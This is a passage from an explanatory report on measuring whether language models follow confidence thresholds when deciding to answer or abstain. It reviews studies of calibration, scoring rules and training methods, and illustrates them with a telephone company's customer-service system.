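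Describing the stakes is closest to how people use these systems, but it makes a test the hardest to score. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) used three versions of a prompt. The first only offered an option to abstain, the second also warned of the consequences of a wrong answer, and the third put the model under much heavier emotional pressure. On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo abstained 20% of the time with the first version and 34% with the second. The rate moved in the right direction, but the warning didn't say how bad an error would be, so we can't tell whether 34% was too high or too low.

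The phone company could do better because it knows its own costs. It could describe a handover and a wrong answer in enough detail for an experienced member of staff to estimate their costs, £5 and £20, then compare the system's behaviour with a threshold of 75%. It should ask a few staff for their estimates first, since different people may infer different thresholds from the description.

### Telling the system how its answers will count

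Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker knows how errors and abstentions affect the score. Most popular benchmarks don't state this, and most give nothing for "I don't know". When a wrong answer also scores nothing, the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making. Of the ten benchmarks the researchers examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and even there it could score less than an answer with factual errors.

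Tests of two OpenAI models show how much an unstated scoring rule can affect a comparison. Researchers gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning how answers would be scored and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
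| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When the stated rule favours guessing, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its earlier score was lower because it had abstained, not because it had less knowledge. A threshold test should therefore include a run with no penalty for errors, to measure how many questions the system can answer correctly when it has no reason to abstain.

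The Nature article also describes a test of a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the researchers scored answers on accuracy and didn't state the scoring rule, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When they stated a penalty of 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

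Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the rule gives developers a consistent reason to adopt the safeguard, even when errors carry no penalty. The evidence for the no-penalty case is weaker, because in that run they replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers. The result therefore doesn't show that abstaining after a disagreement helps when errors carry no penalty. The safeguard also helped under an unstated penalty of 1 point, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The main advantage of stating the rule is that a single system can do well at every penalty, because it can use the rule to decide when to guess and when to abstain.

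Customers almost never say how sure they want a system to be, so questions without a stated threshold give a better idea of what the system will do by default. The company should test both kinds of question. If its system behaves well only when the prompt states a threshold, the company will have to put one in the system's standing instructions.

### Measuring what the system does

The system has already given an answer and a confidence for every question, with no option to pass, so the company can grade answers that the system later withholds. The company asks the questions again at each threshold, in fresh conversations, changing only the threshold or the payoffs in the prompt.

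The table shows the results the system would get on the 100 test questions if it always acted on its stated confidence. The system got 40 of 50 right at 90% confidence, 21 of 30 at 70% and 5 of 20 at 50%. The last column shows the points for a policy that uses each group's actual accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty | Abstention rate | Accuracy of answers given | Points | Points if it always answered | Points for the best policy |
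|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0% | 66% | 43.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 20% | 76% | 32.5 | 15 | 32.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 50% | 80% | 10 | −36 | 10 |
| 85% | 5.67 | 50% | 80% | −16.7 | −126.7 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 | 100% | – | 0 | −580 | 0 |

At a 60% threshold, the system gives 61 right answers and 19 wrong ones, which earns 61 − 28.5 = 32.5 points. Always answering would earn only 15. At an 85% threshold, the system answers the 50 questions on which it is 90% confident and loses about 16.7 points, whereas abstaining on everything would have scored zero. The system applies the threshold correctly but is overconfident, because only 80% of those answers are right.

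The score can show how many points a system loses through poor calibration and how many it loses by ignoring the threshold. Suppose another system has the same answers and the same confidence, but at the 85% threshold it also answers the questions on which it is 70% confident. It loses 46.7 points, but would have lost 16.7 if it had applied the threshold to its own confidence, so the other 30 come from ignoring the threshold. Recalibration could recover the 16.7 points, but recovering the other 30 would require better instructions, more training or a separate program that applies the threshold for the system.

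The abstention rate is harder to interpret by itself. This system only ever reports confidence of 90%, 70% or 50%, so moving the threshold between 70% and 90% should not change the rate, which is 50% at both 75% and 85%. Without the confidence values, that result could look as if the system had missed the change. The company should look at those values first and choose thresholds that fall in different gaps between them.

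Accuracy among the answers given can mislead too. If the system answered all 100 questions at the 60% threshold, 66% of its answers would be right, but it would earn 17.5 points less than if it declined the 20 questions where it has only a 25% chance of being right. The threshold applies to each answer separately, and a high average can hide many answers below it.

A better check is to compare neighbouring thresholds. The system gives 30 answers at the 60% threshold that it withholds at 75%, so between 60% and 75% of them should be right, and 70% are. It gives 50 answers at 85% that it withholds at 95%. At least 85% of these should be right, but only 80% are. The company can use this check even on a system that doesn't report its confidence.

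This check is for a property that Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A system is behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise abstains. (One sentence of the preprint has this the wrong way round.) They suggest testing for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. A system can pass even if it reports its confidence badly or has two faults that cancel out, so passing is better evidence of how it behaves than of why.

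Estimating scores at high thresholds also takes a lot of questions, because the scores depend on a few errors. At a threshold of 99%, one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones. The loss of 16.7 points at 85% has a standard error of about 19, so the company can't yet be confident that abstaining would have been better. The "best policy" column uses the same answers to choose the policy and to score it. As with recalibration, the company should instead estimate each group's accuracy from a separate set.

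### Why one penalty is not enough

If the company had tested only the 60% threshold, it would have found nothing wrong, because the system gets 32.5 points there, the highest score its answers allow. It would have got the same score if it had ignored the instructions and always answered when its confidence was above 60%.

A test with a single fixed penalty can't show whether a system would decline to answer more often if errors were penalised more heavily. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, also has a fixed penalty. Such tests can rank systems for people who consider errors as bad as the penalty implies.

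### One score for all thresholds

A tester who wants a single overall score has to decide how much weight each threshold gets, and the choice of scoring rule can set those weights without anyone noticing. In the table, the system falls 5 points short of the best policy at 40% and 16.7 points short at 85%, so the fault at 85% looks far worse. If abstaining earned t points and errors lost none, the shortfalls would be 3 points and 2.5, reversing the order even though the system's choices and the thresholds are the same.

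Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the points over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, using penalties for errors and giving every threshold equal weight. Their Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that a system with stated confidence s answers at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. A right answer earns 1 point at each of those thresholds, and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Averaging over all thresholds gives

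s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A right answer at 90% confidence therefore earns 0.90, a wrong one loses 1.40, and a wrong answer at 99% loses 3.62. Always abstaining scores zero. Like the Brier score, this scoring rule is proper.

The company's system scores 0.32 on its 100 answers, and recalibration would raise this to 0.35. If it reported 66% for every answer, it would score 0.29. The 100/99 system would score −0.57, worse than never answering, despite its perfect discrimination. A wrong answer at exactly 100% has no finite score, so the tester has to cap confidence just below 100%. The choice of cap affects the results because a wrong answer scores −3.62 at 99% and −5.91 at 99.9%.

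Wu and colleagues scored 12 models on medical questions, competition mathematics and SimpleQA. All 12 scored above zero on the medical questions and below zero on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and calibration error (0.68 and 0.69), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with close to 100% confidence, and calibration error differs little between a wrong answer given with 95% confidence and one given with 99%.

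Recalibration raised Llama's score to 0.02. This large improvement came only from removing the harm caused by the original confidence values. A model that is right 19% of the time and reports 19% confidence for every answer also scores about 0.02, so the recalibrated confidence was of little use for deciding which questions to answer.

Giving every threshold equal weight also gives extreme thresholds a large effect on the loss. For a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence, about two fifths of the loss comes from thresholds above 99%, which the phone company will probably never use. Wu and colleagues allow for other weights, so the company could count only thresholds between, say, 60% and 95%.

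Rewards for abstaining lead to a much milder score. If abstaining earns t points and errors earn nothing, the average over all thresholds is

½ × (1 + y − (s − y)²)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the constant and the factor of a half, this is the reward with a Brier term that Damani and colleagues used for training. The Brier score and the Behavioral Alignment Score thus both reflect decisions about when to answer, but they differ in how heavily they count errors at high thresholds.

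The Behavioral Alignment Score applies the threshold to a system's stated confidence, so despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the system itself abstains. A system that reports its confidence accurately but answers every question, whatever the stakes, can get an excellent score. To find out what its own system does, the phone company has to let the system choose whether to answer at several thresholds and average the points it earns.

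### Questions with no right answer

Many tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer as they stand. Wu and colleagues mention AbstentionBench, a large 2025 benchmark whose questions leave out necessary information, rest on false premises, depend on out-of-date facts or ask about matters of opinion. A good system should decline to answer these directly, whatever the penalty for errors. But on an ordinary hard question, a system that is 80% sure should answer at a threshold of 75% and abstain at 85%. A system could therefore spot every unanswerable question and still ignore thresholds.

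In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) combined unanswerable questions with penalties. They took mathematics questions with ten options, removed the correct one, and let models choose one of the other nine or abstain. They first discarded 119 of the 1,237 questions because the answer key was doubtful or another option might have been right. In one discarded question, the key gave the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots as 1:04, but the equivalent 15:60 was also an option.

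To rule out ignorance, the researchers looked at questions that each model had answered correctly three times out of three with the right option present. When that option was missing, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly worked out a sum as about 1.582, then chose 1.618 because it was the closest option. It seems to have answered as if one of the options had to be right.

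Kim and Jung's scoring gave 4 points for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining, which sets a threshold of 20%. They also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, which set thresholds of about 11% and 33%. For the six models they tested this way, the share of wrong choices differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between penalties. This doesn't prove that the models ignore penalties, because a model that detects that the right option is missing should abstain at all three. If a model instead assigns all its probability to the nine options, its best guess has at least an 11% chance, so it can never expect to gain by abstaining at the smallest penalty.

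The instructions had a much larger effect. When the prompt gave only the points and told the model to maximise its expected score, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time. Telling it to abstain if it was unsure made little difference (32.5%), but telling it to abstain if none of the choices was correct cut this to 9.1%. That last instruction helped all six models. It prompted them to check whether any option was correct, which is a different task from deciding whether they were sure enough to answer.

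A test that includes unanswerable questions should report results on them separately, because a single abstention rate can mix a gain on these questions with a loss on the answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues made half of their 2,900 questions unanswerable, and recorded correct abstentions on that half and accuracy on the other. From the mildest prompt to the most severe, GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions on the Carnatic music questions rose from 33% to 62%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48% to 38%.

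The phone company needs both kinds of question. If it mixed them, its system could appear to respond to the threshold when it was only responding to whether customers had said which contract they had.

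## Whether systems change their behaviour at a threshold

Published threshold tests have given conflicting results. GPT-4o declined more questions when its instructions required more confidence, but ten other models kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. The tests used different instructions, questions and models, and the differences in instructions probably caused much of the conflict.

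### GPT-4o with a free choice

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most thorough test, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in four phases. In the first, they asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and in the second they added that option. In the third, they altered the internal state of one model, and in the fourth they stated a threshold.

As the first section showed, declining 56.6% of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of similar questions. If its confidence was as informative on the test questions and followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, answering only the 43.4% of questions it was most confident about would have raised its accuracy to roughly 94%.

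Confidence was the best predictor of which questions GPT-4o would decline to answer. An extra ten percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Its effect was about ten times that of a question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. But by a common measure of fit, confidence alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in abstention.

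The prompt included a false warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options". This may have led GPT-4o to decline some questions regardless of its confidence that its answer was the best of the four.

### Steering Gemma

In the third phase, steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. Without steering, the rate was 28.2%. Something inside the model clearly controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer.

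Kumaran and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing two sets of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In one set, Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than it gave to abstaining, and in the other the gap was small. The sets differ both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to abstaining, so steering towards "low confidence" may partly have pushed it directly towards abstaining.

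The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect of steering came from moving probability between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Their first measure includes the probability of abstaining, so it can't rule out that steering changed that probability directly. Steering also did little to improve Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. It got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered about a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

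### GPT-4o with a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, researchers instructed GPT-4o to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, then answer if the estimate was above a threshold and otherwise abstain by asking an all-knowing model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At higher thresholds, GPT-4o abstained more often and a larger share of its answers were right.

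Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule to these decisions. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it is

T₅₀ = scale × confidence + shift

where T₅₀ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For a model that follows its instructions exactly, T₅₀ equals its confidence, so the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence,

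T₅₀ = 1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46.4

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but its T₅₀, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was only 46%. For confidence below about 54%, the formula gives a negative T₅₀, so GPT-4o would usually abstain even at a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions (Moon, 2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*). It should have answered all of them, because even blind guesses would have met that threshold.

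The change was also far too gradual. For an answer with 80% confidence, the fitted rule implies that GPT-4o would abstain about 72% of the time at a threshold of 75%, and 80% of the time at a threshold of 90%. A model that followed the instructions exactly would never abstain at the lower threshold and always abstain at the higher one.

The benchmark of 1 and 0 assumes that GPT-4o relied on the confidence that the researchers measured from its token probabilities and then recalibrated. If it relied on a lower confidence than this, it could have followed the instructions more closely than the fitted rule suggests. Kumaran and colleagues think it may instead have treated errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions, and the data fit either explanation.

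Three other models had scales of 0.66 (Gemma), 1.05 (DeepSeek) and 1.49 (Qwen). However, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe models that were already known to abstain, and give little evidence of how common such models are.

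### Models that kept answering

Wang and colleagues gave ten models a penalty for errors and left them to work out the threshold. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The threshold therefore ranged from about 9% to 99%. The questions came from a school mathematics set, a graduate science set and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

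The penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained or on the confidence they reported. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, which set thresholds above 90%. The researchers divided the points by one plus the penalty so that scores could be compared across penalties, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

| Model | Average confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied to its stated confidence |
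|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Applying the threshold outside the model recovered most of the lost points, so the main fault was in how the models used their confidence. But all ten models still scored below zero because they were also overconfident. Some of their wrong answers had a stated confidence above the threshold, and a better decision rule couldn't fix that.

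The basic prompt may have encouraged the models to answer. Its list of scores mentioned abstaining, but was followed by an instruction to "provide your best answer". A second prompt added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. The wording is therefore a less likely explanation, though the second prompt still included the request for a best answer, and neither prompt stated the threshold.

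### Four payoff settings

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, also gave models payoffs but no threshold. They tested six models from 2024 on four-option medical, general and graduate science questions. Two of the four payoff settings penalised errors heavily, and the other two made even a blind guess worthwhile.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the science questions. Scores are points per question, divided by the points for a right answer, and refusing every question scores zero. For the last column, the researchers split the task into three requests: answer the question, estimate the confidence, then compare expected scores to decide whether to answer.

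| Right / wrong | Threshold | Not told the payoffs | Told the payoffs | Three requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.336 | −3.210 | −0.054 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.416 | −1.412 | −1.115 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.444 | 0.424 | 0.442 |

Telling GPT-4o the payoffs made almost no difference. With a penalty of 8, its score rose by 0.126, about what the model would gain by refusing 2% to 4% of the questions.

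Three separate requests helped a great deal at a penalty of 8, but much less at a penalty of 4. A likely reason is that GPT-4o often gave a confidence between 80% and 89%. If it did, it would correctly act on that confidence by answering at a penalty of 4 and refusing at a penalty of 8. It would still lose points at a penalty of 4, because it was right on only about half of these questions. The separate requests would then have fixed its decisions but not its overconfidence.

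Putting the same three steps into a single prompt brought no consistent gain for the six models. In one sample reply that went wrong, the model's confidence was 95% and the penalty was 8, so answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. The reply left out this calculation and said that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain.

The clearest result comes from an extreme setting in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions. When Wu, Tam and colleagues removed the questions and offered the same payoffs as a plain gamble, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out the best choice, but usually failed to do so when they also had a question to answer.

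### Described risks without an option to abstain

Servajean and Servajean used the three two-answer tasks on which they had measured meta-d′. They either told the models that one answer carried a high risk or didn't mention risk. The models could require stronger evidence before giving the risky answer, but they couldn't abstain.

Signal detection theory measures this with the position of the cut-off:

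c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

In the earlier example, the phone company's system said yes to 84% of the customers who may leave early and 16% of the others, so c is 0. If the company tells the system that a wrong yes is costly and c rises to 0.6, it will say yes to about 66% of the first group and 5% of the second. It will be no better at telling the groups apart, but it will make fewer wrong yes answers and more wrong no answers.

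GPT-5 moved its cut-off in the right direction in all three tasks, with c below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 usually did too, but in two comparisons with the prompt that didn't mention risk, one of them showed no significant change. A few other shifts were too small to clearly matter in practice.

The prompts didn't say how serious the risk was, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 moved its cut-off far enough. If both answers are right equally often and the risky error is k times as bad as the other, the best cut-off is ln(k)/d′. For GPT-5's values of d′ in the confidence experiments, a cut-off of 0.6 is best when the risky error is about four to seven times as bad. The risk descriptions also changed d′ itself in a few cases, by as much as 41% for GPT-5, so they affected more than caution.

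### A high abstention rate without a threshold

In a study dated November 2026, Moon tested 12 small models with an explicit threshold. They were versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. Moon instructed the models to abstain if their probability of being right was below the threshold, and told them how many points they would get for abstaining.

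At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Even then, the models did not appear to follow the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

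A system that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. Moon counted these reversals, and in one model they affected 40% of the questions. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answers or the system's stated confidence, so the phone company could run it on questions from real customers.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their confidence. The models saw one of their own answers and a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", then chose whether to give the answer. In that example, they should have given it at a threshold of 50% and withheld it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Poor confidence estimates can't explain this result, because the models were given the probability.

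### Explaining the conflict

| Study | Models | What the instructions gave | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | A threshold | Right direction, but GPT-4o abstained too much |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including GPT-5-mini | A penalty for errors | Almost none |
| Wu, Tam and colleagues | Six from 2024, including GPT-4o | All the payoffs | Slight when errors were expensive |
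| Servajean and Servajean | GPT-5 and two others | A description of the risk | Mostly in the right direction |
| Moon | 12 small open models | A threshold and the points for abstaining | None, or slightly in the wrong direction |

GPT-4o appears in two of these studies. It responded to a stated threshold but hardly at all to payoffs, so differences between models can't fully explain the results. The most obvious explanation is that a stated threshold leaves the model less to work out, but this is an inference, because the studies also differed in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues used obscure factual questions, required a single number as the reply, and described abstaining as asking for advice. Wu, Tam and colleagues used science questions and told the model to write out its reasoning first.

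Moon's small models did not change their behaviour when the threshold was stated. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues, who also stated a threshold, found that four leading models abstained more as it rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a model that always abstained. Together, these results suggest that a model changes its behaviour only if it is fairly large and the threshold is stated, but no single experiment here varied both model size and whether the threshold was stated.

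The kind of question explains less of the conflict, because Moon's models failed on short factual questions much like those on which GPT-4o responded to the threshold. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain the conflict either. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost fewer points in RiskEval with its reasoning mode on, but its decisions seldom matched its stated confidence when penalties were high, whether the mode was on or off.

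The best-supported explanation is that models have strong habits about when to abstain, which small changes of wording can switch on or off. The evidence comes from comparisons within single studies, where little else changed. One extra line made the models in Moon's study abstain far more often, and a rewording made Gemma abstain when it had barely done so before. In Kim and Jung's test with no right option, the instruction also mattered much more than the penalty. The models in Servajean and Servajean's study may have responded so readily because they only had to choose between two ordinary answers, so a habit of always answering could not interfere. This is a guess, but adding an option to abstain to their test could check it.

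Newer models may do better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in RiskEval, from December 2025. The phone company should run the test on the exact version it plans to use. It can find out which instructions that version follows by giving it a threshold, the equivalent payoffs and a description of the stakes in turn, while keeping everything else the same.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

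If models don't follow thresholds by default, developers can try to train them to. The obvious method is to put a different threshold in each training prompt and score the reply with the matching penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with mathematics problems on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model learned to abstain, but its abstention rate didn't depend on the threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero.

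They had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. One version used Damani and colleagues' reward, which includes a Brier term. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.71, although it solved far more of the problems.

The improvement partly carried over to factual questions from SimpleQA, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The model's calibration error there was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31, although Wu, Liu and colleagues describe its calibration as on par with both. It answered only 6% of these questions correctly, so it was still badly overconfident, and it had learned to report its confidence but not to act on it.

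*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first method failed because of how the training procedure rescales rewards. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In most groups, this removes the threshold's effect on the size of the rewards.

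Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer gets −1 and each abstention 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. At a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer gets −9. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1. The model gets the same feedback even though the penalty is nine times as large. The threshold affects the feedback only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

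When He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, high thresholds had too much influence, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged because it scales every reward at a given threshold by the same factor. They raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model first got a strong signal about the threshold and later a more stable one.

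The method worked on a model of the same size. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention across eight question sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%. With the original method, abstention hardly changed. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the response to the threshold almost disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation.

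At the highest target, where the prompt asked for 90% accuracy, the trained model still reached only 81%. Results were worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion parameters got only 8% right when it had to answer. Across thresholds, it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, and its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the requested level.

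Training the decision directly also had no clear advantage over training confidence and applying a threshold outside the model. With all questions pooled, the direct method scored higher at 30 billion parameters (0.261 against 0.236) and lower at four billion (0.214 against 0.235). At four billion, the direct method fell short of its targets by less, 0.013 on average against 0.090. But the formula gives exactly 0.090 for a model that answers nothing at the 90% target and meets all the others, so the model with the external threshold may have been more cautious rather than more overconfident.

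Two other attempts had less success. In one of them, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. They found no consistent gain. They used the same rewards as He and colleagues but fixed b at 1, and He and colleagues' model also failed to distinguish thresholds at that setting. This may explain the result, but so may the smaller amount of training, since Terven and colleagues used 504 questions and He and colleagues used 30,000.

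Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model at two thresholds, and it didn't respond consistently to other thresholds. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop abstaining. A version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had set in advance.

Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate model, the selector, to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of the questions with the selector, compared with 20.2% with a filter based on the original model's recalibrated P(True). The share of those answers that were wrong was also lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%. On a second set of questions, the selector beat the filter but scored lower than always abstaining.

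A separate program that applies the threshold is probably the safest choice for the phone company. It guarantees that the system never answers more questions when the threshold rises, as long as the confidence values stay the same, but the decisions can still be poor. When Moon calibrated such a program on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program did worse at a threshold of 75% than simply telling the models that they could reply "I abstain". The company should therefore calibrate the program on its own customers' questions.

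### Finding the fault

Suppose the phone company's system answers almost every question at a confidence threshold of 90%, and many of its answers are wrong. There are three possible faults, each needing a different remedy: the system may be overconfident, it may answer even when its confidence is below the threshold, or it may not have recognised that it could hand a question over.

The company can first check whether the system understands its instructions. It asks the system what it should do if it is 70% sure of an answer, first with a threshold of 50% and then with one of 90%. The company should also try a prompt that states the threshold as a percentage and specifies the reply the system should give to hand over a question. If the system then starts to follow the threshold, rather than just abstaining more often, the old instructions were the problem.

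Next, the company tells the system how likely its answer is to be right and lets it decide, as Moon did. If the system decides well with this figure but badly without it, its own confidence is probably at fault. If it decides badly even with the figure, its policy is at fault. A system can pass this check and still fail to use its confidence when it also has to answer a question, as did the models that handled plain gambles well. The company should also apply the threshold to the confidence the system gave in a separate conversation and see whether the score improves.

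A system can have several of these faults at once, as the models in RiskEval did. The table shows what the company would see if the system had only one.

| Check | Poor confidence | Poor policy | Misunderstood instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare confidence with graded answers | Confidence is too high or too low, or doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones | Confidence is accurate | Confidence is accurate |
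| Ask what to do at 70% confidence with thresholds of 50% and 90% | Correct | Usually correct | Wrong, or confused about the option to abstain |
| State the threshold and name the reply for abstaining | Little change | Abstention may rise or fall, but still doesn't follow the threshold | Decisions start to follow the threshold |
| Tell the system its chance of being right | Decisions become correct | Decisions often stay wrong | Decisions stay wrong until the instructions are clearer |
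| Apply the threshold outside the system to its stated confidence | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Remedy | Recalibrate, or find a better measure of confidence | Apply the threshold outside the system, or train the model to follow it | Rewrite the prompt and repeat the test |

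## Testing whether results hold across contexts

The phone company has tested its system's confidence and its response to thresholds, but only in one setting. Each question had a single wording in English and came at the start of a conversation, and all the system's tools worked. Real customers misspell words, write in other languages and change the subject halfway through, and the contract database sometimes fails. A correction worked out in one setting may be wrong in another, so the company has to find out how the system's accuracy, calibration and decision policy vary between settings.

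### One change at a time

The company can use its existing test as a baseline, change one thing, and compare the new results with the baseline question by question. If it changed both the language and the subject and accuracy fell, it couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

Some changes should make no difference to the system's behaviour, but others should. For example, if the contract database fails, the system should become less confident. The company should write down what it expects before it runs the tests.

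| What changes | How to change it | What should stay fixed | What may rightly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ask the same question five times in fresh conversations | Answer, confidence and decision | Nothing |
| Wording | Use five versions that staff agree mean the same | Answer, confidence and decision | Nothing |
| Answer format | Ask for a sentence, a yes or no, or one of four options | Calibration and decision threshold | Accuracy and confidence, because options make a question easier |
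| Language | Use translations checked by a bilingual employee | Correct answer, calibration and decision threshold | If accuracy falls, confidence should fall and handovers should rise |
| Subject | Compare bills, contracts and roaming | Calibration and decision threshold | Accuracy, confidence and handovers |
| Tool faults | Make the database time out or return half a record | Calibration and decision threshold | Confidence should fall and handovers should rise if information is missing |
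| Conversation length | Ask the question after none, five or twenty other messages | Everything, if those messages are irrelevant | Answer and confidence, if the customer has added relevant facts |
| Stakes | Change the cost of an error | Answer and confidence | Handovers, by the amount the new threshold requires |

Repeated runs come first because they show how much the system's answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose two runs of the same question give different answers 8% of the time, and two rewordings give different answers 10% of the time. Rewording then adds only about two percentage points of disagreement.

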